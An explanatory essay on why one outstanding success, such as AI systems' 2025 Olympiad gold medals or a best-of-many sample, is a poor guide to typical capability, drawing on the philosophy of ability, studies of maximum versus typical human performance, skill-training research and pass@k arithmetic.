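# What exceptional demonstrations show about typical human and AI capability

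## What does one outstanding success show?

A demonstration is a success at some task that somebody reports as evidence of what a person, a group or a machine can do. Examples include a weightlifter's record and a proof written by an AI system with three mathematicians steering it. Readers tend to infer more from a demonstration than it shows, such as how strong people are from one lift, or what an AI system would do for any user from one proof. Both inferences go from maximum performance (the best result a person or system gives when effort, help and conditions are all favourable) to typical performance (the result to expect from an ordinary member of a stated population, or from an ordinary run of a system, under usual conditions). A run, or attempt, is one complete try at a task, from the same starting point as the other tries.

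In July 2025 Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, described how much an outstanding result can differ from typical capability. He was discussing the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for high-school students. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were announcing gold-medal scores for their AI systems at the time. Each country sends six students, who have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems with pen and paper. They may not talk to each other or to their team leader. A gold medal that year took 35 points out of 42, the equivalent of five perfect solutions out of six.

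Tao then imagined the team leader, often a professional mathematician, changing the rules. The leader allows several days for each question and rewrites the questions in a form the students find easier. The students can use computer algebra, proof assistants, textbooks and the internet. All six work on the same problem together, sharing partial results and failed attempts, and the leader redirects anyone who spends too long on an idea the leader knows is hopeless. The leader submits only the best solution to each question, and if none is good enough, the team withdraws and nobody hears that it took part. The students still write every solution themselves, but Tao judged that a team that might not always reach bronze under the ordinary rules could reliably reach gold under some of these changes. He concluded that an AI tool's capability can vary by several orders of magnitude with the resources,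 the assistance and the way people report the results, so it is not "a singular quantity".

Several of these changes had counterparts in that month's AI results. Google DeepMind described a system that explored many lines of solution in parallel, with extra thinking time, a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints on Olympiad questions. OpenAI reported conditions closer to the students' own (two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools, no internet), but for an experimental model that it did not plan to release for months. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* likened the common practice of generating several solutions and keeping the strongest to students who work separately and then meet to choose which paper to hand in. (Who had the standing to certify the scores became a dispute of its own.)

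A fair reply to Tao is that nearly any teenager given all of these concessions, short of an internet search or a hint that amounts to the answer, would still score about zero, because the help only works for someone who already has talent. The altered rules therefore spoil comparisons between close rivals, and between machines and medallists, but not the broad conclusion that machines had become good at Olympiad mathematics. That seems right, but it leaves open how well the same systems would have worked for a user in ordinary use, which is usually what people want to know.

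### Four claims, and three ways to be atypical

Much of the disagreement about a result like this comes from people defending different claims with the same evidence. At least four are in play:

- The thing is possible.
- Someone can do it with help.
- An ordinary person, or an ordinary run of the system, can do it.
- Someone can do it reliably.

One genuine success is enough to show that a task is possible. A correct proof, for example, stays correct however many wrong drafts came before it. The success also shows that someone can do the task with help, which is useful to others if the report describes the help well enough for them to supply it. To judge what ordinary people or ordinary runs can do, a reader must also know how this performer and these conditions compare with the usual ones. Judging reliability requires more tries. Reliable performance is also different from typical performance.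 A darts champion hits the bullseye repeatedly, but this doesn't show how well a pub's customers throw. Many of those customers will hit it occasionally, though none will do so reliably.

Tao (2026) later separated some of these claims for a set of technical research problems in a timed experiment. Human specialists had already solved the problems. Tao thought that a single prompt to the AI systems of that February would not solve them, that other specialists with AI tools could presumably solve a fair fraction, and that a non-specialist would struggle even to check the output. His assessment of the same software therefore depended on who was using it. *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, makes a similar distinction about the 2025 gold medals. It counts them mainly as a gain in reliability, because the five problems that the systems solved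 were of easy to medium difficulty for the contest and earlier systems had already managed problems of that kind. The systems failed the sixth problem, but it was so hard that this ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

A demonstration can be a poor guide to ordinary cases because of who took part, what help they had, or how many attempts went unreported. Tao's thought experiment holds the first of these constant, since the same six students sit the exam under every version of the rules. But those students were already a selected group. Gold goes to roughly the top 8 per cent of contestants, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, which also cautions that because every country sends six, whatever its population or school system, the contestants are probably not all among the best young mathematicians in the world. "As good as an Olympiad contestant"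 is therefore a rather mixed standard. Selection also matters when judging AI results, because an unreleased experimental model is hand-picked too.

AI systems can receive many kinds of help in a demonstration. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, ask evaluators to state which system they tested and the context in which it operated, including the means of access, settings, auxiliary tools and limits on computation. Without those details, readers cannot tell whether someone else could repeat the result or what resources that would take.

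Then there are the missing attempts. The leader who discards five papers out of six acts as a selector, meaning whatever picks one answer from several runs, and the team that silently withdraws removes a failure from the record altogether. How much this matters depends on how many attempts went in the bin. The writer Gwern Branwen (2020), in *GPT-3*, an account of getting poetry and fiction out of OpenAI's language model of that name, reported the figure openly. With the largest version of the previous model, GPT-2, it had taken 50 to 100 poems to find one worth showing. With GPT-3 and a well-tuned prompt it took about five, perhaps as few as three. A reader who sees only the chosen poems cannot recover that ratio, and the ratio is what tells the reader how much to hope for from the next poem. (Evaluators have standard scores for the two extremes: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k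 runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k do.)

### When a success shows an ability

The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued in 1975 that doing something does not prove that one is able to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes his example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime and cannot do it again. The hit was possible, since it happened, but Kenny held that the player has no ability to hit the bullseye. He was arguing against the idea that ability is a kind of possibility. In most logics of possibility, whatever is actual is possible. If Kenny is right, the matching rule for ability, that whoever does something is able to do it, is false.

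Kenny's other example concerns a pack of cards. Someone holding the pack face down can pick, on request, a card that is either red or black, but cannot pick a red card on request, or a black one. Similarly, a system may always solve at least one problem from a list of a hundred, even though its owner cannot name in advance any problem it will solve.

Philosophers who reject Kenny's conclusion can reply that "able" has more than one sense. Alfred Mele distinguishes simple ability, in which people are able to do whatever they in fact do (including rolling a six with a fair die), from intentional ability, which requires some control over the outcome. On this view, the darts player had only the simple ability to hit the bullseye. Both sides agree that a single hit doesn't show whether the player had control, and this matters more than their disagreement over the word "able".

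A trained tennis player standing at the service line with racquet and ball has the specific ability to serve, because nothing stands in the way. The same player, miles from any court and without a racquet, keeps a general ability to serve but cannot exercise it. A general ability may also be narrow. Simon Kittle calls an ability local if its owner can exercise it only in a small range of circumstances, such as on a well-kept court with hardly any wind. A staged demonstration provides similarly favourable conditions, so it is good evidence that the performer had the specific ability at that moment, but much weaker evidence of what they could do in harder conditions.

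Single failures deserve the same suspicion as single successes. A good golfer who misses an easy putt still has the ability to make it. On Romy Jaster's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, people have an ability if they succeed in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. This covers both the golfer and the darts player. Machine-learning researchers have independently reached a similar view. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability as a regularity across many test items of similar structure, and warns that one failed item may reflect an unstable run, an ambiguous question or an error in extracting the answer.

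Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* is the fullest attempt to apply the philosophy to AI. They argue that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They show why reliability matters with an imaginary model named UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each piece of text at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any passage that a real language model has ever produced, so if one success were enough, it would count as capable of everything those models have done.

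"Tried" is in scare quotes because it has a technical sense, which is needed because reliable success can also be a coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model correctly answers 57 without doing any addition. Harding and Sharadin propose testing whether the output changes when something relevant to the task changes, such as 23 becoming 24, and stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the plus sign being written as "plus". If both hold, the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at adding, and in their sense the model tried. The same test can expose a model that has memorised the answers to an exam.

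Harding and Sharadin's full definition requires a model to succeed reliably across many versions of a task, but only under *some* set of background conditions, which include the wording of the prompt and the software around the model. The evaluator may search for the most favourable set. A single lucky success therefore does not establish a capability, but reliable success with a carefully chosen prompt can. The definition also excludes outputs on which the model did not try, though Harding and Sharadin advise caution when few outputs remain. These rules are reasonable for deciding what a model is capable of, but a measure of typical performance must include the excluded outputs, because a user who asks for a sum and receives a refusal or a digression has not received an answer. Harding and Sharadin do allow for a narrower, "deployment-specific" capability, for which the evaluator holds fixed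 whatever real users cannot change, and they treat what users can do with a model as a separate question.

### Competence, performance and the meaning of failure

Psychologists and linguists have long searched for favourable conditions. They distinguish competence, what a creature or system knows, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. A native English speaker may say "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing how to conjugate the verb. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who compare humans with machines have neglected this distinction. Infants' clumsiness, for example, hides what they know about gravity. They drop their toys as if unaware that unsupported objects fall, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an unsupported object floats than at one in which it rests on a surface.

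The distinction could easily become an excuse for any failure, but Firestone gives a case where it did not. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but perhaps they just have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. His failure was much better evidence that the competence was missing, because signing does not require a human vocal tract.

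Firestone wants "species-fair" comparisons, which allow for the different constraints on humans and machines, and that allowance has to be made for both. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes "anthropofabulation", the bias of scoring a nonhuman against an inflated idea of human competence. People's mistakes then count as mere performance errors, while the machine's count as ignorance.

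Branwen drew a bold rule from the same reasoning: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." (Sampling means having the model generate text.) In July 2020, *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a MetaFilter discussion, quoted the rule from a tweet in which Branwen added that most of GPT-3's apparent failures had gone away with a better prompt or better settings. The supporting analogy is an IQ test, which a child can fail out of boredom, fear or spite but is very unlikely to ace by accident. Some evidence also supported the rule. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had collected questions that a version of GPT-3 inside a text-adventure game got wrong, and when Douglas Summers-Stay put them to GPT-3 directly, it solved half of them. Another user's post from that July, also titled *GPT-3* (2020), made the same point, that a failure proves only that the prompt did not work.

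Kenny's darts player is an awkward case for Branwen's rule, because hitting a bullseye by accident is not very hard given enough throws. How much one success proves depends on how likely a fluke was, and that varies enormously between tasks. UNIFORM would take an astronomically long time to write a correct two-page proof, so one such proof from a real model is strong evidence that something other than chance produced it, though that could be memory. On a true-or-false question, UNIFORM is right half the time. The rule therefore works well for long, exact answers and badly for short ones, and it weakens further with every unreported attempt. Even where it holds, it concerns only whether a model has the knowledge, and a model that has it can still fail to produce it on nine runs out of ten.

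The other half of the rule is also too strong if "prove" has its usual scientific meaning. Branwen had tested GPT-3 on parity, a task where the right answer is 0 or 1, and found that the model gave each answer a probability of almost exactly 50% no matter how many worked examples the prompt contained. As with Nim, a failure that persists despite serious efforts to fix it is evidence that the ability is absent.

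### How often is "can"?

If one success is too little to show ability and a perfect record is too much to ask, a natural alternative is to define "can" by a success rate. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this to study whether a kind of training gives language models new abilities or only brings out old ones. It classifies problems by the chance that a single run solves them. Below about 0.023, it counts the model as incapable, because if 128 runs all fail, one can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than 3 in 128. From 0.125 upwards, it counts the model as capable, because eight runs will then average at least one success. Problems in between are transitional. The upper threshold is meant to distinguish stable ability from lucky guesses.

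A success rate of 0.125 is a low bar for everyday purposes. A single run fails seven times in eight, and a user who makes eight runs still has about a one-in-three chance of seeing no success. The threshold suits someone who can make eight runs and has a way to identify a successful one, such as a proof checker.

The arithmetic in the same study also shows how help can move a system from incapable to capable. If a model gets each of five independent steps right 30 per cent of the time, it solves the whole problem about 0.24 per cent of the time, well inside the incapable range. Training that raises each step to 70 per cent raises the overall rate to about 17 per cent, which counts as capable. An expert can get a similar effect without further training. If the expert can recognise a wrong step and allows up to four tries at each, every step succeeds about 76 per cent of the time and the whole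 problem about 25 per cent. That is a hundredfold improvement from the same model, which makes Tao's "several orders of magnitude" more plausible as a literal estimate.

Thresholds also make it possible to say how much one success shows. Suppose the darts player announces a single throw and hits the bullseye. A player with a true hit rate below 5 per cent would do this less than one time in twenty, so at the usual level of confidence an observer can rule out rates below 5 per cent, but no higher ones. This puts the player above the incapable range but does not yet show that the player is capable. A second announced hit raises the bound to about 22 per cent, past the upper threshold, so Kenny's complaint that the player could not repeat the performance identified the right weakness. No bound follows if the player had been throwing all evening and a friend filmed only the hit, or if a thousand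 players threw once each and only the luckiest one's film was shared.

The right threshold depends on the task and the stakes. Harding and Sharadin note that some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, may be cause for concern if a model shows them in even one situation. A hospital choosing software to read prescriptions would want a success rate so close to 100% that no feasible number of demonstrations could establish it.

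## How well do people's best performances predict ordinary ones?

A darts player who announces each throw to an observer knows they are being watched, so even a long run of bullseyes would show only how well they throw with an audience. The same player may take much less care on a quiet evening in the pub. Employers face this problem with job applicants, who try hard during a one-hour test and may not try as hard for the next ten years. Psychologists have been measuring how closely people's best and ordinary performances are correlated since 1988, and the correlation is weaker than most people would guess.

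### The same person, watched and unwatched

The first study, by Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli, compared how supermarket cashiers processed items in a test with their everyday figures over four weeks at the till. The cashiers came from 12 chains and formed two samples, of 635 and 735 people, one of new employees and the other of existing staff. The correlation between test and everyday speed was 0.14 in one sample and 0.32 in the other, and for accuracy it was 0.11 and 0.17 (summarised in Xu's 2010 thesis, *Predicting Top Performance*). A correlation of 1 would mean that the everyday figures rose exactly in step with the test scores, and 0 that the test was no guide to them. Both the test and the everyday measures were reliable, so random measurement error cannot explain much of why the correlations were low.

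These relationships are weak. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, and a cashier is faster in the test than about 98 per cent of colleagues, the best guess for that cashier's everyday speed is only around the 61st percentile with a correlation of 0.14, and around the 74th with 0.32.

Sackett and his colleagues set three conditions for a measure of maximum performance. The performers must know they are being evaluated, they must have accepted an explicit or implicit instruction to do their best, and the test must be short enough for them to keep up the effort. Typical performance is an average over a long period in which none of these conditions holds. Most real situations fall between the two.

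Sackett later added that maximum performance is what a person can produce on demand, which excludes luck. He could make seven out of ten basketball free throws when concentrating, so ten in a row would be a hot streak and not his maximum. A player with a 70 per cent success rate will make all ten about once in every 35 sets. Records and other striking demonstrations often combine full effort with luck, so they are probably even worse guides to everyday performance than the cashiers' tests were.

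A test taken in earnest predicts little about ordinary performance, and the usual explanation is that performance depends on both ability and motivation. Nearly all people try hard while they are being watched, so most of the differences in their performance then come from ability, whereas when they are left alone they also differ in how hard they try.

Klehe and Anderson's *Working Hard and Working Smart* tested this explanation in 2007 by recording everything 138 students did during a dull clerical task. The students spent 90 minutes working alone, looking up prices on the websites of two computer retailers. Their computers had games and an open internet connection. After about 45 minutes the experimenter came back, watched for five minutes and left, telling any student who asked that it was "just checking how you're doing".

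| | Before the visit | While watched | After the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on the task | 70% | 82% | 59% |
| Task-related clicks per minute | 9.5 | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| Correct prices per minute | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The students produced between a quarter and a third more while somebody was watching. They worked harder, but their search strategies were, if anything, slightly less efficient during the visit than after it, perhaps because the experimenter distracted them or made them nervous. As expected, scores on a test of relevant knowledge correlated more strongly with output under observation (0.50) than in the unwatched periods (0.33 and 0.25), while time on task mattered more when nobody was watching. Time on task still mattered during the visit, so even watched performance was not a pure measure of ability.

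The students' watched output was a much better guide to their unwatched output than the cashiers' test had been, correlating 0.65 with output before the visit and 0.49 with output after it. The two unwatched periods correlated 0.73 with each other, which is a fairer benchmark than a perfect 1 because people's output drifts even when conditions stay the same. By that benchmark, five minutes of observation predicted unwatched output quite well. But this was one simple task on one afternoon, and Klehe and Anderson excluded eight more students who had walked out because they found it too boring or too strenuous. Even the "typical" figures therefore describe only people who were willing to stay.

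A field study, *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008), found a weaker link. In it, 167 business students rated one another as team members on a scale from 0 to 4, for both a five-day project and four months in a study group. They knew during the project that their teammates' ratings would affect their grades, but didn't know during the four months that they would be rated. The average rating was only slightly higher for the project (3.37 against 3.20), yet the correlation between the two ratings was just 0.34. Similar averages therefore don't mean that the same people will do best in both settings. Some of the mismatch may come from the raters, since different classmates judged the students in the two settings.

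Researchers who pooled the available studies estimated the overall correlation at 0.42, which would put the star of the cashiers' test at about the 80th percentile in everyday work. The correlation varied with task complexity, type of measure and study setting, but not meaningfully with the length of time involved. The estimate is rough. Sackett complained in 2007 that hardly any study had compared best and ordinary performance fairly, using the same reliable measure at the same level of detail and point in time. Field studies rarely manage that, and laboratory studies are too short to show what people do over months.

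The gap between people's best and usual performance differs from person to person, so no standard adjustment can correct for it. When Xu observed 48 sushi chefs at work in Canada, the gap varied with how long they had been in the job and how well they regulated their own behaviour.

Employers nevertheless routinely infer ordinary performance from best performance. Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, note that applicants take hiring tests under maximum conditions, while the job ratings used to check those tests mostly reflect typical ones. They suggest that this mismatch helps explain why it is so hard to develop a hiring procedure that accounts for more than about 25 per cent of the variation in job performance. But some of those ratings may also reflect maximum performance, because a supervisor who stops behind an employee's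 desk has much the same effect as the experimenter in the price-search study. Sackett and his co-authors found that supervisors' ratings of cashiers followed the cashiers' test results more closely than their everyday figures.

Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2017) pooled studies of ability and motivation and found a pattern that fits this account. Ability mattered more than motivation for performance in training and laboratory tasks, while the two mattered about equally on the job.

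### How far the best workers exceed the average

A cashier who performs very well for ten minutes may be average for the rest of the month. A record-holder also differs from most people on ordinary days, so besides the gap between a person's best and usual performance, there is a gap between the exceptional person and everyone else.

*Individual differences in output variability* (Hunter, 1990) estimated how much workers' output varies in different kinds of jobs. The standard deviation of output (roughly, how far a worker usually is from the average) was about 19 per cent of average output in simple jobs, 32 per cent in moderately complex ones and 48 per cent in highly complex ones. It was considerably larger in sales jobs. If output follows a bell curve, a worker who outproduces 99 per cent of colleagues makes about 1.4 times the average in a simple job and 2.1 times the average in a highly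 complex one. A top performer is therefore a worse guide to other people in complex work, which is also the kind that tends to attract impressive demonstrations.

The two gaps can also multiply. If being watched raised output in a complex job by 30 per cent, roughly as it did for the students looking up prices, a worker at the 99th percentile would produce about 2.7 times as much in a demonstration as the average worker does when unwatched. Nobody has measured both gaps in the same job, so this figure is only an illustration.

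For complex jobs the bell curve cannot be quite right, because with a standard deviation of 48 per cent of the average it implies that nearly 2 per cent of workers have negative output. A common alternative that avoids this is the lognormal curve, which has a longer upper tail and in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. With the same average and standard deviation, the best worker in 10,000 produces about 2.8 times the average under the bell curve and 4.9 times under the lognormal. It is hard to tell which curve is right from data on a few hundred ordinary workers, because the curves differ most where there are fewest workers.

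Under the lognormal curve, an ordinary worker in the middle of the ranking produces about 10 per cent less than the average, because a few very productive people pull the average up.

### The student who learned to remember 79 digits

The comparisons so far have been between exceptional and ordinary performers, or between the same person trying more and less hard. Practice complicates these comparisons because an ordinary performer may become an exceptional one.

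The best-known case concerns digit span, the number of random digits a person can hear once and repeat in order. For most adults it is about seven. Chase and Ericsson, in their work on skilled memory, write that experts at mental arithmetic generally have a digit span two or three times the normal one, as a side effect of their skill. Such cases could not settle an old dispute about whether exceptional skill comes from extensive practice or unusual talent, because nobody had tested these experts before they took up mental arithmetic.

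Ericsson and Chase started with an unexceptional student, Steve Faloon. In Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, Ericsson recalls that Faloon was about as typical a Carnegie Mellon undergraduate as they could have hoped to find. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980) reports that after more than 230 hours of laboratory practice, his digit span had risen from 7 to 79, and he equalled memory experts with lifelong training on other memory tests with digits. Its abstract concludes that, with a suitable system for memorising, "there is seemingly no limit to memory performance with practice."

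Faloon's large gain in memory for digits did not carry over to letters, because he had learned a method specific to digits. In such a method, the learner turns each short group of digits into something already stored in long-term memory, such as a historical date, so that 1, 0, 6, 6 becomes a single item, the Norman conquest of England. The learner also needs an orderly way to find these items again. Chase and Ericsson propose that experts attach what they already know to the current situation and can then retrieve it directly and very fast, which makes their working memory larger within their own field. A stock of dates doesn't help with a string of consonants, so someone who heard only that "a student can now remember 79 things" would expect far too much of Faloon.

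The other claim is that any ordinary student could do the same. Faloon started out ordinary, so his success is much better evidence for this than the feats of a lifelong expert. But he was only one person, and he was probably unusual in being willing to practice for 230 hours, the equivalent of an hour every weekday for nearly 11 months. His success suggested that other people could do it too, but to test that, researchers had to choose the learners before knowing who would succeed.

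### Training people who are not stars

*Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes an early test of this kind. Two people with average memory spans learned to turn digits into dates or concrete nouns and to use the method of loci, in which people picture items at points along a familiar route and then retrace it in imagination. They then practised doing this faster. After training, they could reproduce strings of 80 to 90 digits, given one to ten seconds per digit. The study included only two people, but it was a stronger test of the method than Faloon's case in one respect. The researchers taught a system based on theory, whereas Faloon invented his own and might have owed his result to a knack for inventing systems.

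*Mnemonic-trained brain tuning to a regular odd-even pattern subserves digit memory* reports a similarly narrow gain. A group of children spent 22 days learning to link digits with images, a technique that world-class memory performers use. Their short-term memory improved, but the benefit generalised only to a limited extent.

Experts may also do something different from what a course teaches. According to *The method of loci in the context of psychological research*, a review of many studies, expert memorisers who use the method sometimes rely less on imagined movement through space and more on language or sequence. A training study can therefore show that a technique helps ordinary people without showing that it would bring them to the experts' level, or that the experts reached that level in the same way.

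Some blind people click with their tongues and use the echoes to detect objects around them. *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Evidence Accumulation in Human Click-Based Echolocation* compared four blind experts, who had between 11 and about 57 years of practice, with 21 sighted people who had none. This comparison can show how experts differ from novices, but not whether the novices could learn the skill, because the groups differ in both sight and experience, and the researchers recruited the experts for their proficiency.

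In *Human click-based echolocation*, Norman, Dodsworth and colleagues (2021) trained blind and sighted people aged 21 to 79 to echolocate, using 20 sessions over ten weeks that included practical and virtual navigation tasks. Both groups improved considerably on every measure, and in some cases they performed about as well as expert echolocators by the end. The sighted trainees did better than the blind ones on some tasks. The analysis suggested that age explained this better than sight did, as the median age was 26 in the sighted group and 45 in the blind group.

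This is good evidence that echolocation does not require a rare gift or a childhood without sight, but weaker evidence about how well a randomly chosen person would do. The results described as "in some cases" comparable to experts were the best in the group. A reader who remembers only those will judge ordinary ability by exceptional performance, which is the mistake the study was meant to correct. The average gain and the share of people who finish the course are better guides to what the next trainee should expect.

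Volunteers for such studies are also a selected group. *Changes in primary visual and auditory cortex of blind and sighted adults*, a study of another ten-week echolocation course, recruited whoever was available and willing. None of its 12 blind participants had practised echolocation before, but 11 had been blind since birth and the other since the age of three months, so their results may not apply to someone who loses their sight at 70.

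As with digit span, the new skill did not carry over to a related task. Thaler and Norman (2021), in *No effect of 10-week training in click-based echolocation on auditory localization*, found that blind people who had learned to echolocate were no better than before at judging where other sounds came from.

### What people can do now, and what they could learn to do

Before the ten-week course, the participants could not echolocate well, but they were capable of learning, and afterwards many of them could do it well. The claim "ordinary people can echolocate" could therefore mean that people already have the skill or that they could learn it, and evidence for one is often useless for the other. A survey of untrained people measures their present skill but not how much they would gain from a course. A successful course shows that the skill can be learned, but it hardly changes how many people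 have it unless many others take the course.

Whether untrained or trained performance matters depends on the decision. A town designing a street crossing has to assume that most blind pedestrians do not echolocate, just as a manufacturer testing a medicine bottle has to assume that buyers have had no training in opening it. A rehabilitation service deciding whether to offer echolocation lessons needs to know how well people do after training and how many hours the training takes. The same applies to researchers choosing people to compare with an AI system, because a volunteer would set a very different standard after ten weeks of practice than before it.

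A training result can help the rehabilitation service only if the service's own clients also attend. Participants in Norman and colleagues' experiment attended 20 sessions. If a service offers the same course and half its clients stop after the third lesson, it will train far fewer echolocators than it planned, even though the study was right about what people could learn.

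## How does picking the best of many attempts change a score?

The trainees who matched expert echolocators were the best of a group that needed ten weeks of lessons. An AI developer can select the best of many attempts much faster, by running one system a hundred times on the same problem. We can mostly work out by arithmetic how much this raises the score.

Suppose a single run solves a task with probability p, and the outcome of one run has no effect on the next. A run fails with probability 1 − p, so k runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is what remains:

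pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance that all k succeed is simpler:

pass^k = p^k

For a single run, the chance of at least one success and the chance that every run succeeds both equal p, but they diverge quickly as runs are added. If p is 10 per cent, ten runs include at least one success 65 per cent of the time, while two runs both succeed only 1 per cent of the time.

Most tests have many tasks, so an evaluator has to apply the formulas to each task before averaging the results. Two imaginary agents show why. The steady agent has a 70 per cent chance of solving each task. The patchy agent always solves half the tasks and has a 40 per cent chance of solving each of the others.

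| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 70% | 97.3% | 34.3% | 2.8% |
| Patchy agent | 70% | 89.2% | 53.2% | 50.0% |

The two agents have the same pass@1 score. The steady one is better for someone who can try three times and recognise a success. Someone who needs the same job done correctly every day is better off with the patchy one, provided they give it only the tasks it always solves. For any given average success rate, pass@k is highest and pass^k lowest when the rate is the same on every task, so the average alone doesn't determine either score.

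El Filali and Bedar argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) that an agent that fails occasionally may be unacceptable even if its average score is high.

### Estimating the scores from real runs

Nobody knows p in advance. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, worked out how to estimate pass@k for Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. The evaluator makes n runs on a task, with n at least as large as k, and counts the c runs that succeed. If C(n, k) stands for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the estimate is

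pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only failures. With ten runs, three successes and k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible groups contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7 per cent. Chen and colleagues made 200 runs per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

A more obvious method is to take the observed success rate, here 30 per cent, and put it into the first formula. This gives 83.2 per cent, and the method is too low on average. The simplest case is a task with a true p of one half and an evaluator who makes two runs to estimate pass@2. The right answer is 75 per cent. A quarter of the time both runs fail and the obvious method gives 0. Half the time one succeeds and it gives 75 per cent, and in the remaining quarter it gives 100 per cent. The average of these is only 62.5 per cent. For pass^k the same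 shortcut errs in the other direction and makes a system look more reliable than it is. The counting method works there too, with C(c, k) / C(n, k) as the estimate. (How many runs an evaluator needs is a question for the later discussion of sampling.)

All of this assumes that the n runs are complete, separate tries. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Pass@k* against treating the unit tests within a single run as if each were a run. A program that passes four of its ten tests has failed the task, but counting the tests as runs gives it a pass@5 of 97.6 per cent. Partial credit can mislead even when runs are counted correctly. In a small pilot on five real software repairs, Jiang and colleagues' agent passed 80 per cent of the hidden tests on average but completed only one repair.

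The best temperature also depends on k, where temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's output is. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8. More varied attempts make it more likely that at least one in a hundred succeeds, but less likely that a single run does. A developer who tunes a system for a best-of-100 result may therefore make its ordinary runs worse.

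### Somebody has to find the right answer

A problem counts towards pass@k if at least one of k attempts is correct, but to use the correct answer, somebody has to pick it out. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of a best-of-k chosen by an oracle that already knows the tests, and measured how much of the gain remains without the oracle. Their improved model, Codex-S, solved 37.7 per cent of the problems in one try. With 100 tries per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5 per cent. When they instead chose the answer with the highest average probability according to the model, the score was 44.5 per cent, an increase of about a sixth of the possible gain.

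How much of the gain a selector can capture depends on the mistakes it makes. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid, so anyone who can pay for k runs can achieve the pass@k success rate in practice. Someone still has to check that the formal statement has the intended meaning. A test suite is less strict because it catches only the errors its writer thought to test for, so some wrong programs get through.

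A majority vote picks the most common answer without checking it, which helps if the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake and does harm otherwise. With 101 runs on a question with two possible answers, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time if each run is right 60 per cent of the time, but only about 2 per cent of the time if each run is right 40 per cent of the time. In both cases pass@101, the chance that at least one run is right, is practically 100 per cent.

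Experts can judge answers when no test exists, but they read slowly, so the number of wrong answers they have to read matters a lot.

Even a fairly accurate checker can accept mostly wrong answers when right answers are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of answers are right, and a checker passes every right answer and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers it passes 100 right ones and 495 wrong ones, so only about 17 per cent of the accepted answers are right. More runs do not raise this share, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. With 1,000 runs, the chance that at least one answer is right (pass@k) is over 99.99 per cent, but a user who takes the first accepted answer is still wrong about five times in six.

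Adding a second checker with the same error rate would raise the share of accepted answers that are right to about 80 per cent, provided its mistakes were independent of the first checker's. On an easier task, where half of all answers were right, about 95 per cent of the answers accepted by the original checker alone would be right. A checker that works well on routine problems may therefore fail on the hard ones that make impressive demonstrations.

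In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), security researcher Sean Heelan reports both the hits and the false alarms from a real search. He ran OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on a section of the Linux operating system that contained a serious flaw he already knew about. The model found the flaw in 8 runs and raised false alarms in 28. In another 100 runs on a larger body of code, it found the known flaw once. The reports from the other runs included a previously unknown flaw, and he put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50.

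The headline "AI finds unknown flaw in Linux" was true, and the finding was valuable. But a single run of o3 on the larger body of code had perhaps a 1 per cent chance of finding either flaw. Someone who ran it 100 times but couldn't tell real flaws from imaginary ones would have been left with mostly wrong reports. Heelan told a reader that if there is some way to verify the results, it does not matter if 99 per cent of them are nonsense.

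### The best of many scores

Some results are scores on a scale rather than right or wrong. If scores follow a bell curve, how far the expected best of n independent draws exceeds the mean depends only on n and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. If x is measured in standard deviations from the mean, the chance that one draw falls below x is Φ(x), the share of the bell curve to the left of x. The chance that all n draws, and therefore the best one, fall below x is Φ(x)^n. The expected best is the mean of this distribution of best scores.

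| Number of draws | 1 | 2 | 10 | 27 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best, in standard deviations above the average | 0 | 0.56 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

The best of ten attempts averages about one and a half standard deviations above the mean, and ninety more attempts add only one more standard deviation. Taking the best also rewards inconsistency. If a system averages 65 points with a standard deviation of 5, its best of ten attempts will average about 73. A system that averages only 60 but has a standard deviation of 10 will reach about 75.

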